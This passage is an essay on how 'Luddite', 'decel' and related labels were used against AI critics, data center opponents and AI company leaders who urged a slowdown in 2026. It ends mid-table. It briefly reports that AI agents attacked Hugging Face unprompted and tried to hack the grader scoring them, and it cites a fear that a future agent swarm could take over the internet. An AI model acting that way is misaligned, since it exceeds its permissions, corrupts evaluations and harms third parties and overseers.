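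Both can happen, depending on who pays for the equipment. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 million megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour covers $100 of those costs. A data center then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours.

| What the new customer requires | Fixed cost per megawatt-hour for everyone else |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, because the grid has spare capacity | $80 |
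| $50 million a year of new plants and lines, shared by all customers | $120 |
| The same new equipment, paid for by the data center alone | $80 |

The third row is roughly what the big technology companies promised at the White House in March, when they agreed to build or buy their own power and cover the cost of upgrades. Critics said nobody could enforce the pledge. The GRID Act was an attempt to make such commitments enforceable by law. If it worked, it would protect households without stopping construction.

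The best argument for pausing first is that power plants and lines last for decades, and if a utility builds them for a data center and the AI company fails, the utility's other customers may have to pay for them. Early in 2026, Texas was considering a rule that would make large electricity users prove their financial commitment in advance. The risk to other customers makes a short pause easy to defend while regulators write such a rule, but it doesn't justify a pause that lasts until Congress has also settled the future of work.

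Electricity bills are also a simpler explanation for the moratorium's popularity than any effect of the word "Luddite". Anger over power prices helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, as Daly noted, and towns had begun passing bans months before Sanders made his video. Companies were also planning far more data centers, so more people might end up living near one. Republican messages about data centers then turned from positive to negative at the beginning of 2026, according to a Washington Post analysis summarized by FlowingData. Nobody has shown that the insult slowed the movement or that resentment of the insult helped it.

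### Does the word fit better here?

The label "Luddite" seems to fit a data center moratorium better than it fit the targets of the Luddite Award, who had talked about machines that did not yet exist. The Luddites attacked machines within their reach, and a data center is a building full of machinery, with neighbors who can hear it. Amanda Litman, who runs an organization that recruits Democratic candidates, told NPR that data centers were the most tangible form of the threat people see in AI. WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* includes her remarks.

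The resemblance weakens because the croppers and weavers objected to machines that did their own jobs, while most people who oppose a data center object as neighbors and electricity customers. They would have similar complaints about a noisy factory. Sanders's warning about jobs is closer to the Luddites' grievance, but it concerns AI in general, since a warehouse worker in Ohio could lose a job to a model running in Oregon.

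The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that a closer precedent is the Minnesota farmers who fought a high-voltage power line in the 1970s. The line crossed their land, but they had little control over it and saw no benefit from it. After hearings and lawsuits failed, some people toppled the steel towers at night. Their methods were closer to the original Luddites' than any city council's have been, but they had electricity at home and wanted to keep it.

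Few of the people who want moratoriums are Luddites in the dictionary sense. Hawley would accept data centers that did not raise anyone's rates. Debora Juarez, a Seattle council member who said she would stop AI and data center development entirely if she could, comes much closer to that definition. Sanders is between them. He has named terms on which he would allow construction to resume, but nobody knows how to meet all of them.

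The suggestion that Luddites always lose fits this case even less well, as Harsanyi conceded in his own headline. Most of the framework knitters of 1811 could not vote, but in November voters approved several ballot measures limiting data centers and elected candidates who had promised further limits.

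## AI company leaders who asked for a slowdown in 2026 and what they were called

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also asked for slower development. Unlike most opponents of data centers, they were building AI, so critics could hardly accuse them of disliking the technology. A few critics accused them of cowardice, but more accused them of greed, bad faith or helping China.

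### "Hand-wringing" and "fear-mongering"

American officials had already used other words for AI caution. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety." He also warned that when a large, established company seeks safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

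In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no leading model had rapidly improved itself and left the others behind. In October, after a co-founder of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By regulatory capture he meant shaping the rules to shut out competitors.

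Vance's label, hand-wringers, implies that the people urging caution are afraid, like the stereotypical Luddite. Sacks calls them fear-mongers, which means that they frighten others and may not be afraid themselves. Sacks's label fits a successful company better because it presents caution as a business plan.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He pointed out that the California safety law his company had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said he would prefer a single federal standard.

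### What the employees and Amodei asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. They did not call for an immediate halt.

Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

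Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Sacks had said a year earlier that this was not happening. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and had tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Berkowitz (2026) reported that warning for Axios in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

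Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
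3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for laboratory research, but the letter's signers also wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up independent auditors. Neither depended on having better models to study, and three years later Amodei was asking for outside evaluators himself.

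In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit the use of AI to build AI, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government would have power over the general pace of development. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His plan is much milder than Yudkowsky's ban on superintelligence and, unlike Sanders's bill, would not stop data center construction.

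Dario Amodei's rivals quickly backed his September essay. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) collects these responses and adds that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed broader outside testing in an internal memo.

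### How opponents replied

Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied the same night. He told Amodei to "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The next morning Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on two television programs that he opposed a moratorium and that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. President Trump, visiting Ireland, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

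In a series of posts on Monday 14 September, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, ending that post with a warning to "Traitors, and Leakers" (Ewall-Wice, 2026, *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, he compared the fear that AI would destroy humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Vance supported him and mocked the companies for "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*).

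That afternoon the editors of the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published *Hey Dario* (2026). In the rest of the headline, they told Amodei to "Shut Up And Dribble", repeating what a Fox News host had said to the basketball player LeBron James in 2018 after he talked about politics. They called Amodei perhaps the most annoying chief executive in the country and quoted Sacks's reply at length.

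| Charge | Who made it, in September 2026 | Words used | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | "Everyone should make fun of them now" | Slashdot |
| Fear | The Free Beacon's editors, 14 September | "handwringing and thumb-sucking" | Washington Free Beacon |
| Invented danger | Trump, 14 September | "HOAX" | Stan |
| Self-interest | Sacks, 12 September | "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" | Washington Free Beacon |
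| Self-interest | Michael Burry, an investor | "self-serving" | Slashdot |
| Hypocrisy | Trump, 14 September, on Amodei | "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" | Ewall-Wice |
| Help to China | Trump, 14 September | "the only one that is happy about it is China" | Ewall-Wice |

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is not in the table because he gave advice and accused no one. "Run as fast as you can," he told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September. He thought new rules were unnecessary because a company could wait to release a product until it knew the product was safe. Nvidia sells most of the chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Delaying a release works for dangers that begin when customers get the product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so during an evaluation, so delaying their release would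 not have prevented the attack.

Hardly anyone accused Amodei of not understanding AI. LeCun came closest when he recalled that in 2019 Amodei had thought GPT-2, an early language model, too dangerous to release openly. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the largest version for nine months and released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. That false alarm did little harm, and it is weak evidence about the danger of systems that have already broken into another company. Burry argued that language models are not general intelligence, so there was nothing meaningful to slow down. Two months later, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*, one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous problems in mathematics. A company could slow the progress of such a system whether or not it counts as general intelligence.

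Along with the charge of fear, the Free Beacon's editors repeated a comparison by the magazine editor John Podhoretz, who had likened Amodei to J. Robert Oppenheimer telling President Truman in 1945 that he had blood on his own hands and asking for international control of atomic energy. Truman later called Oppenheimer a "crybaby scientist". But in June 1946 Truman's own government proposed international control at the United Nations, in a plan based partly on Oppenheimer's work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

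Trump's talk of a hoax was also at odds with his actions. On 29 September he and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they should not (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord was weak, but a president who thought the danger wholly imaginary would have had little reason to arrange audits for it. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

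### Where "Luddite" and "decel" went

None of the replies quoted above contains the word "Luddite" or "decel". In the September essay, Amodei wrote that advocating regulation had led people to accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He didn't list "Luddite", and he would have had no reason to leave it out if he had been hearing it often.

People still used "Luddite" as an insult in 2026, however. David Friedberg applied it to the fear of losing jobs, the Washington Post's editors used it against Sanders, and David Harsanyi used it against campaigners who opposed data centers. Speakers seem to have chosen the word according to the target, since it suited people who might lose something to the machines but made little sense for the men who owned them. ITIF had run into this problem in 2016, when it conceded that Musk and Hawking were not really Luddites. The word was even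 harder to apply to Amodei in 2026, because his company was one of the leaders in the field.

The absence of "decel" is more surprising, because Amodei wants to slow AI and fits Cambridge Dictionary's definition. The 1,100 employees fit even better, since accelerationists had pictured the typical decel as someone with a comfortable job at a large technology company. One likely reason is that "decel" is a pun on "incel", which is a poor fit for the heads of leading AI companies. Accelerationists may still have used the word on social media that week. Its absence from the most prominent replies shows that politicians and editors preferred other words, but is weak evidence about everyone else.

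"Doomer" lasted longer, partly because Amodei used it too. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) advised readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both believing that disaster was inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Eight months later he asked for a slowdown himself. He could say that the evidence had changed, and some of it had, but he had helped to keep in use a word that his opponents applied to him.

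People who worry about AI more than Amodei does also had a name for him. Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that AI could kill everyone, reported in November that many critics were accusing Anthropic of "Handoverism", a plan to let powerful AI systems take over decisions from humans. Mowshowitz thought this gave Anthropic too much credit, since in his view it had no plan. Amodei replied to the accusation at length on Twitter.

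### "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission"

Sacks's reply makes a better argument than its tone suggests. If Amodei thinks his models are improving dangerously fast, Sacks argued, he can stop improving them without a new law or an exemption from existing ones. Sacks added that a company whose AI enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous product liability, and that customers already avoided models that behaved unpredictably. After the Hugging Face attack, he thought trading some power for reliability was simply good business.

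Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone loses its lead to one that does not. Suppose that, of two equal laboratories, each one that slows down makes both safer, which is worth 2 units to each. A laboratory that slows down while the other races also loses 3 units of business to its rival. The table shows the result for one laboratory.

| | The other laboratory races | The other laboratory slows |
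|---|---|---|
| It races | 0 | 5 |
| It slows | −1 | 4 |

Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and both end up with 0. If they agreed to slow down together, both would get 4. Sacks's advice to go ahead would leave them at 0.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that a laboratory slowing alone loses 3 units of business. If it loses only 1, it ends up with 1 instead of 0 and should slow without waiting for anyone. Sacks was in effect claiming that the loss is small. The companies' behavior suggests otherwise. TechRadar's writer observed on 16 September that none of those calling for restraint had said which upcoming model would be delayed. So people who accuse the companies of continuing to race are giving evidence against Sacks's view that the market will slow them down.

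Liability also has limits, because it works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. Amodei was talking about hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, more than most companies could pay.

Sacks's argument about the "cartel" was stronger. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and companies can easily present such an agreement as responsible. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. They settled without admitting guilt. An agreement on the pace of AI could protect the public or protect the companies from competition, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Saunders wrote that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the companies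 wanted, but that the House was due to vote that week on who should pay for data centers' electrical equipment.

### Who would gain from the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Compliance costs are one way this happens. If a safety rule costs every company $20 million a year, a firm with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20%. The start-up may close, leaving the large firm with one fewer competitor.

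Anthropic has a lot to gain or lose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that it was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Burry suspected that the warnings were advertising, since a product that might take over the world sounds valuable. He also thought a slowdown could hide growth that was already weakening. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation, though a network opposed to state regulation had by then raised more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president and others.

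In the September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase helps the critics, because if every company slows equally, the leader stays in the lead.

The details of his proposals fit the charge less well. A start-up far behind the leaders has no frontier model to assess or delay, and the California law that Sacks blamed for harming start-ups exempted most of them. The limit on AI building AI would probably hold the leader back most, because without it the company with the best model can use that model to build the next one sooner and pull further ahead. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to give up that advantage unless it expected a rival to gain it first.

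Trump's argument also conflicts with Sacks's. "When, in the History of Business," Trump asked, had the leaders of an industry called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy"? The same regulation can't both bankrupt a company and enrich it, so at least one of the two men has misjudged the effect. Philip Morris supported regulation of its own industry in 2009, when it backed a law that let the federal government regulate cigarettes. Smaller rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would preserve Philip Morris's lead, while health charities supported the law because they expected it to reduce smoking. A company can gain from a rule that is also good for the public, so showing that Anthropic would gain does not show that its proposal is bad.

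Karpf drew a more useful conclusion from the conflict of interest than Sacks, who used it to argue against a regulatory approval process. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial competition made the dangers worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself and thought Amodei already had too much power. If companies cannot be trusted to describe their own motives, they probably need more outside supervision.

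Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whom Google dismissed in 2020, complained instead that the companies talked about extinction "to avoid discussing actual harms, like autonomous weapons". But Amodei had spent part of the previous winter in a dispute with the Department of War over how it could use Anthropic's models, so autonomous weapons are an awkward example to use against him.

### Whether Anthropic slowed down

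On 5 November a group reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as it had the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Amodei's essay had already said that development was speeding up at Anthropic and gave this as a reason for concern, so the finding does not contradict it, though it looks bad beside the essay's statement that "we must slow". The only step he had promised to take alone was to admit the evaluators, who had started work by November.

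He wants a limit on the pace of AI development but meanwhile keeps up with his competitors. That is not hypocritical if slowing down alone would be dangerous or useless, but it means nobody can check whether he would really obey the limit.

By December there was some evidence that he would. Michael Parekh wrote in his technology newsletter that Anthropic had begun applying its own version of the limit on AI building AI, with a wait of 14 days. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for the law. The shorter wait fits his argument, because a company can accept only a short delay if its rivals accept none. It also fits a company that wanted credit for slowing down while giving up little.

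Anthropic answers the wider charge by pointing to its record. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He described a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a safety practice once job candidates start choosing the company that has it. He admitted that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore gives Anthropic a reason to go faster whenever a competitor catches up. Amodei is not a neutral judge of whether the safety practices Anthropic has spread are worth the speed it has added, and outsiders can't easily judge this either.

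A better measure of speed would help. "Twice as quickly" could refer to how often a company releases models, how much those models improve or how fast its engineers work, and these can differ widely. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predicted text, and proposed that companies use this measure to track the pace. Without an agreed measure, nobody could settle a dispute between a company and its critics over whether it was slowing down.

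### The charge about China

Trump, Johnson and the Free Beacon's editors all said that a slowdown would help China. This charge doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, and it is the hardest for him to answer. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. But in 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones. If American companies alone slowed by a year, Chinese companies would probably overtake them within that year.

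Amodei offers two ways to keep Chinese companies from using a slowdown to catch up, and the plan needs at least one of them to work. The United States could keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, or China could agree to slow down too. Amodei is stricter about chip sales than some of his critics. Huang has long argued that Nvidia should be free to sell chips in China, and Parekh wrote that he and Amodei had been on opposite sides about China all year. Someone who wants to beat China at AI has more reason to worry about those sales than about outside evaluators at Anthropic.

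An agreement with China looked possible at most. On 14 September Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had ruled out putting any obstacles in AI's path, though Stan noted that Trump gave no source for this. Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a footnote. Trump objected that China would not slow down, but he declined to ask it to, and by 2 October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

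The November proposals also fared poorly in Washington. Axios reported that Sacks called them "regulatory capture", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described their reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

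## Critics who take the name Luddite and critics who refuse it

Few of Dario Amodei's opponents called him a Luddite, so he never had to decide how to respond to the label, but critics outside the AI companies do. Some, mostly writers and academics who worry about what AI does to work, call themselves Luddites. Others, including campaigners who want to stop the most powerful AI systems, say they love technology. Readers can't reliably tell how much critics want to restrict AI from whether they call themselves Luddites.

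### Why some critics call themselves Luddites

Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist at Monash University in Australia, opened his essay *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* (2021) with the words "I'm a Luddite", which he called "a proud proclamation". He had noticed that even colleagues who studied technology critically used the word mostly as a joke, when they couldn't share their screens on Zoom. Consultants used it seriously. He quoted a report in which the consulting firm Accenture urged the healthcare industry to embrace AI and warned that excessive caution would create "a luddite culture of following the herd".

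His argument has three steps:

1. The Luddites judged a machine by whom it served.
2. Today's critics of technology companies judge machines in the same way.
3. "Luddite" is therefore an accurate name for these critics, and they should use it.

Sadowski spent most of the essay defending the first step. He wrote that the Luddites understood what the machines were doing to their working conditions and chose their targets. He said that where several owners kept machines in one factory, the Luddites smashed some and spared others according to how each owner did business. He added that many of the machines were not new, since clothmakers had used the gig mill for more than a century.

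Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the rebellion, makes the same argument more briefly. In Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), he defines Luddism as "questioning who machinery serves". In June 2026 he told NPR that a Luddite asks whether people should adopt a technology because it might make somebody rich, or should decide based on how it will change the way they work and live.

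Merchant applied this test to translation software in a podcast that July. Bateman and Merchant (2026), in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, agreed that the software helps travelers greatly. Merchant had used it to order ramen in Japan, where a tourist on a week's holiday would never have hired an interpreter. He objects when a company has AI translate a text and then pays a less skilled person a lower wage to correct it, though the software may be identical in both cases. He wants workers to have a real say in how employers introduce it. He said that reformers in the Luddites' time had proposed taxing machine-made cloth to fund programs to support workers.

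This test is usable and doesn't require hostility to AI. But a machine often serves some people and hurts others. Jon Bateman, who hosted the podcast, pointed out that customers gain from cheap translation, so the conflict is partly between workers and consumers. Merchant admitted he didn't know how to keep that benefit without hurting workers. The same conflict existed in 1811, when a poor family could afford the shoddy stockings that the knitters despised.

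Critics who agree with Merchant that the state and the factory owners deliberately made "Luddite" an insult have a reason besides accuracy to reclaim it instead of looking for a politer name. Sadowski wants the name to be a banner that unites workers, and he was still promoting the idea in January 2025, in The Nation's *How to See Tech Like a Luddite*. The publisher's description of his later book, *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, explains the two figures in its title by saying that people need to know how the machinery of capitalism works, whom the machines serve, and when to rebuild or destroy them.

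### Mueller's call to decelerate

Gavin Mueller, a lecturer in new media at the University of Amsterdam, wants more than a say for workers. In *Decelerate Now* (2020), an article adapted from his book *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), he wrote that Marxists "must become Luddites" and adopt "a decelerationist politics". He published the article seventeen months before Guillaume Verdon announced effective accelerationism, so he was not answering an insult.

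He wants to slow down to give workers time to organize, not because AI might escape control. He thinks employers reorganize work so often, through new software, on-demand jobs and tighter management, that workers scarcely have time to recover, let alone fight. He distinguishes this kind of slowdown from the "slow lifestyle" popular with better-off people, which he regards as a matter of taste.

Mueller's examples of Luddite policy include a proposed tax on robots and a French law against free shipping on discounted books. ITIF had nominated France for its first Luddite Award because of the country's rule on free shipping. Both consider the rule Luddite, but only ITIF means that as a criticism.

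He also claimed that people were "practically unanimous" in wanting to decelerate, because 85 percent of Americans in a Pew poll favored restricting automation to dangerous work. But agreeing didn't require respondents to give anything up, and few who agreed can have meant to do without cash machines and dishwashers.

### Whether the history is too flattering

A writer in Discourse Magazine grants that the Luddites can inspire new thinking about technology, but objects that their modern admirers rely too heavily on a "usable past". For example, the first step of Sadowski's argument, like E. P. Thompson's interpretation, fits the Nottingham knitters better than the Yorkshire croppers, who wanted the shearing frame gone no matter who owned it.

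Sadowski's point that the machines were old is also weaker than it looks. He wrote that factories had used the power loom for decades before the uprisings. The patent dated from 1785, but in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers. The power loom was new to most of those weavers. The gig mill was old in Gloucestershire, but the croppers had kept it out of Leeds. Mueller, who is just as sympathetic to the Luddites, calls the machines they smashed "new."

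Mueller cites the Luddites' phrase "Machinery hurtful to Commonality" to show that they objected only to harmful machines. The phrase comes from an 1812 letter threatening an owner of shearing frames near Huddersfield. The writer promised that the Luddites would keep fighting until Parliament passed a law to "put down" all such machinery. He did distinguish harmful machines from others, as Mueller says, but he wanted every harmful one banned. In that respect he resembles people who want to outlaw one kind of AI at least as much as he does Merchant.

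None of this weakens the case for the policies that modern Luddites favor. Sadowski wants governments to break up the largest technology companies and wants public institutions to manage data for everyone's benefit. If every cropper in Yorkshire had hated machines, the name "Luddite" would fit supporters of these proposals less well, but the proposals would be just as good or bad.

The name Luddite fits some critics of AI badly. Modern Luddites ask whom a machine serves, which assumes that it will serve somebody. Weavers might have been treated well in a factory they owned, but programmers who owned their laboratory could still build an AI that nobody could control. Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that such a system would serve no one. The modern Luddites' remedy, more power for workers, addresses lost wages much better than it addresses extinction.

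### What listeners hear

People who haven't read Merchant know the word mainly as an insult, as he concedes in a passage of *Blood in the Machine* that Karpf quotes. Martin (2021), in *Breaking Things at Work*, a review of Mueller's book, observes that others may consider someone a Luddite just for not wanting a mobile phone. According to The Conversation, the word often just means someone who is hopeless with technology. A critic who says "I'm a Luddite" therefore has to explain the history behind the word, and many listeners won't stay to hear it.

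Merchant (2023) accepted the name Luddite, but first showed that he wasn't one in the dictionary sense. Before calling himself a Luddite in *I've always loved tech. Now, I'm a Luddite*, a column for the Washington Post, he told readers that he had test-driven the first Tesla Roadster, lived for a month on Soylent shakes and written a book about the iPhone.

The name also reminds people of machine-breaking. Scientific American's *There's Nothing Wrong with Being a Luddite* recommends spending some time offline and adds that nobody need destroy the computer systems at work. Sadowski left that possibility open, writing that a new Luddite movement "won't necessarily (or only)" take up hammers against data servers and warehouses. Mueller ended his article by welcoming workers' resistance, "perhaps especially" when it involves breaking things.

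The association with machine-breaking is accurate in Mueller's case, but for other people it is a serious drawback. A campaign against a data center needs farmers, council members and homeowners, and most of them would rather not be asked by a reporter whether they support sabotage. The original Luddites also shot a mill owner dead, though their admirers mention this less often than that the Luddites spared some frames.

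In *Specters of Ludd*, a review of Mueller, Loeb writes that some people find Luddism frightening, others scoff at it, and others think they can learn something important from it. Students seem to accept the name more readily than their parents did. NPR reported that Luddite clubs, whose members give up smartphones, were spreading on college campuses, and that anonymous activists in New York had organized a "Summer of Ludd" with events free of social media. These students want relief from their phones more than limits on AI laboratories, so they have changed the word's meaning again.

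### Why PauseAI says its members love technology

PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began organizing it in 2023, and it has chapters in 15 countries, according to Shaastra, a science magazine. PauseAI's *FAQ* includes the question "Aren't you just scared of changes and new technology?", which makes the same accusation as "Luddite" without using the word. It answers that most members "consider themselves techno-optimists". Many of them love gadgets or work in AI, and they found it hard to accept that a technology they had looked forward to might kill everyone.

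The Future of Life Institute had also stressed in 2023 that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research, and Russell and Tegmark had denied in 2015 that they were Luddites. Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, gave the best short version of this defense in a December 2022 essay on slowing down AI. She wrote that if someone thinks a technology is likely to destroy the world, leaving it out of a high-tech future is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste. (A Berlin company did sell radioactive toothpaste in the 1940s.)

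Grace's reply works because it is about the technology. A person can like toothpaste and still reject a particular tube of it. PauseAI's reply is less useful because it is about the group's members. It gives no figures for how many of them are techno-optimists, and whether they like technology doesn't affect whether advanced AI is dangerous. It also implies that an opponent who disliked new technology would deserve less of a hearing, though that person could still be right about extinction.

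PauseAI has a practical reason to keep its distance from people who dislike AI in general. Its article about its strategy lists the strongest objections to its own work, including that a mass movement might drift, become polarized or "turn anti-AI". PauseAI's proposal would leave almost all existing AI legal. If most of its supporters came to want broader restrictions, its leaders would have trouble settling for what they had originally asked for.

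Critics can refuse the name and still accept the Luddites' argument. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, told Shaastra that technology "is not neutral by default" and that people with resources and power develop it, a view similar to Sadowski's and Mueller's.

| | What they call themselves | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Sadowski | Luddite | Antitrust action against the largest technology companies, and public management of data |
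| Mueller | Luddite, decelerationist | Slower change at work, so that workers have time to organize |
| Merchant | Luddite | A say for workers in how employers use AI |
| PauseAI | Mostly techno-optimists | No more powerful general AI until it is provably safe and under democratic control |

Of the four, only PauseAI asks for an outright ban on a kind of AI, and nobody yet knows how to meet the condition "provably safe." Someone guessing these demands from the names alone would probably be wrong.

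### "I'm not a Luddite, but"

Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, used to begin his talks by saying he would be critical and then adding, "But don't worry, I'm not a Luddite." In an interview with Merchant posted by RIT, he explained that the disclaimer put people at ease. An audience that hears criticism of technology may suspect that the speaker fears it or doesn't know that innovation drives progress.

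People have used the formula for as long as "Luddite" has been a general insult. George Sokolsky used a version of it about atomic energy in 1947, and Ron Leighton used another on behalf of the printers in 1986.

A critic who says "I'm not a Luddite" gains a hearing, but also agrees that Luddites exist and that the audience would be right to ignore them. Someone in the next town who opposes a data center and has no philosophy degree may then find it harder to be heard.

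The formula may not even help the speaker. In experiments published in 2008, the psychologist Amani El-Alayli and her colleagues found that disclaimers such as "I don't mean to sound arrogant, but" tended to make listeners judge the speaker more arrogant, apparently because the disclaimer prompted them to look for arrogance. In a 1981 study of newspaper headlines, Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that a headline denying a person's link to a crime could still leave readers with a slightly worse impression of that person than a neutral headline did.

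Denying a label repeats it, which can do harm when nobody has raised the charge. But when an opponent has just raised it, the audience is already thinking about the word, and silence may look like agreement. Selinger brought up the word himself. In a sense, so did Bernie Sanders in February 2026, when he recalled that people had thought his moratorium a Luddite idea, though he did so to say that opinion had changed.

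A critic can also answer the charge without using the word "Luddite," as PauseAI does. Grace's toothpaste argument would work just as well without the word. But Selinger eventually wrote, after reading *Blood in the Machine*, that maybe he was a Luddite after all.

### Experiments on people who adopt an insult

Nobody in these debates has tested whether taking the name works better than refusing it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on ethnic, sexual and other group slurs. Adam Galinsky, a psychologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues published ten such experiments in 2013 in *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*.

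The first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, examined when people are willing to adopt an insult. Participants thought of a slur for a group they belonged to, which could be as mild as "nerd". Half then recalled a time when their group had power, and the others recalled a time when it had none. Those who recalled having power were much more willing to use the slur about themselves. A similar experiment showed that the group's power mattered, not the individual's.

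In other experiments, people felt more powerful after applying the slur to themselves, and observers thought that they and their group were more powerful. Participants also rated the word less negatively. None of this happened with neutral words such as "woman".

The samples were small. *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2023) reports that two of the ten experiments had an average of 73.5 participants and found effects of 0.52 to 0.65 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as medium-sized. With about 37 people in each of two groups, a measured effect of 0.6 is compatible with a true effect from about 0.1 to 1.1.

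Bianchi and colleagues repeated those two experiments with gay men. The men recalled times when they had used an anti-gay slur about themselves, when another gay man had used it about them, or when a straight man had. In the first study, each of 158 men recalled one kind of occasion. In the second, each of 99 other men recalled all three. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

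| Who used the word | How negative it seemed (first study) | How negative it seemed (second study) | How powerful the man felt (first study) | How powerful the man felt (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 4.3 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
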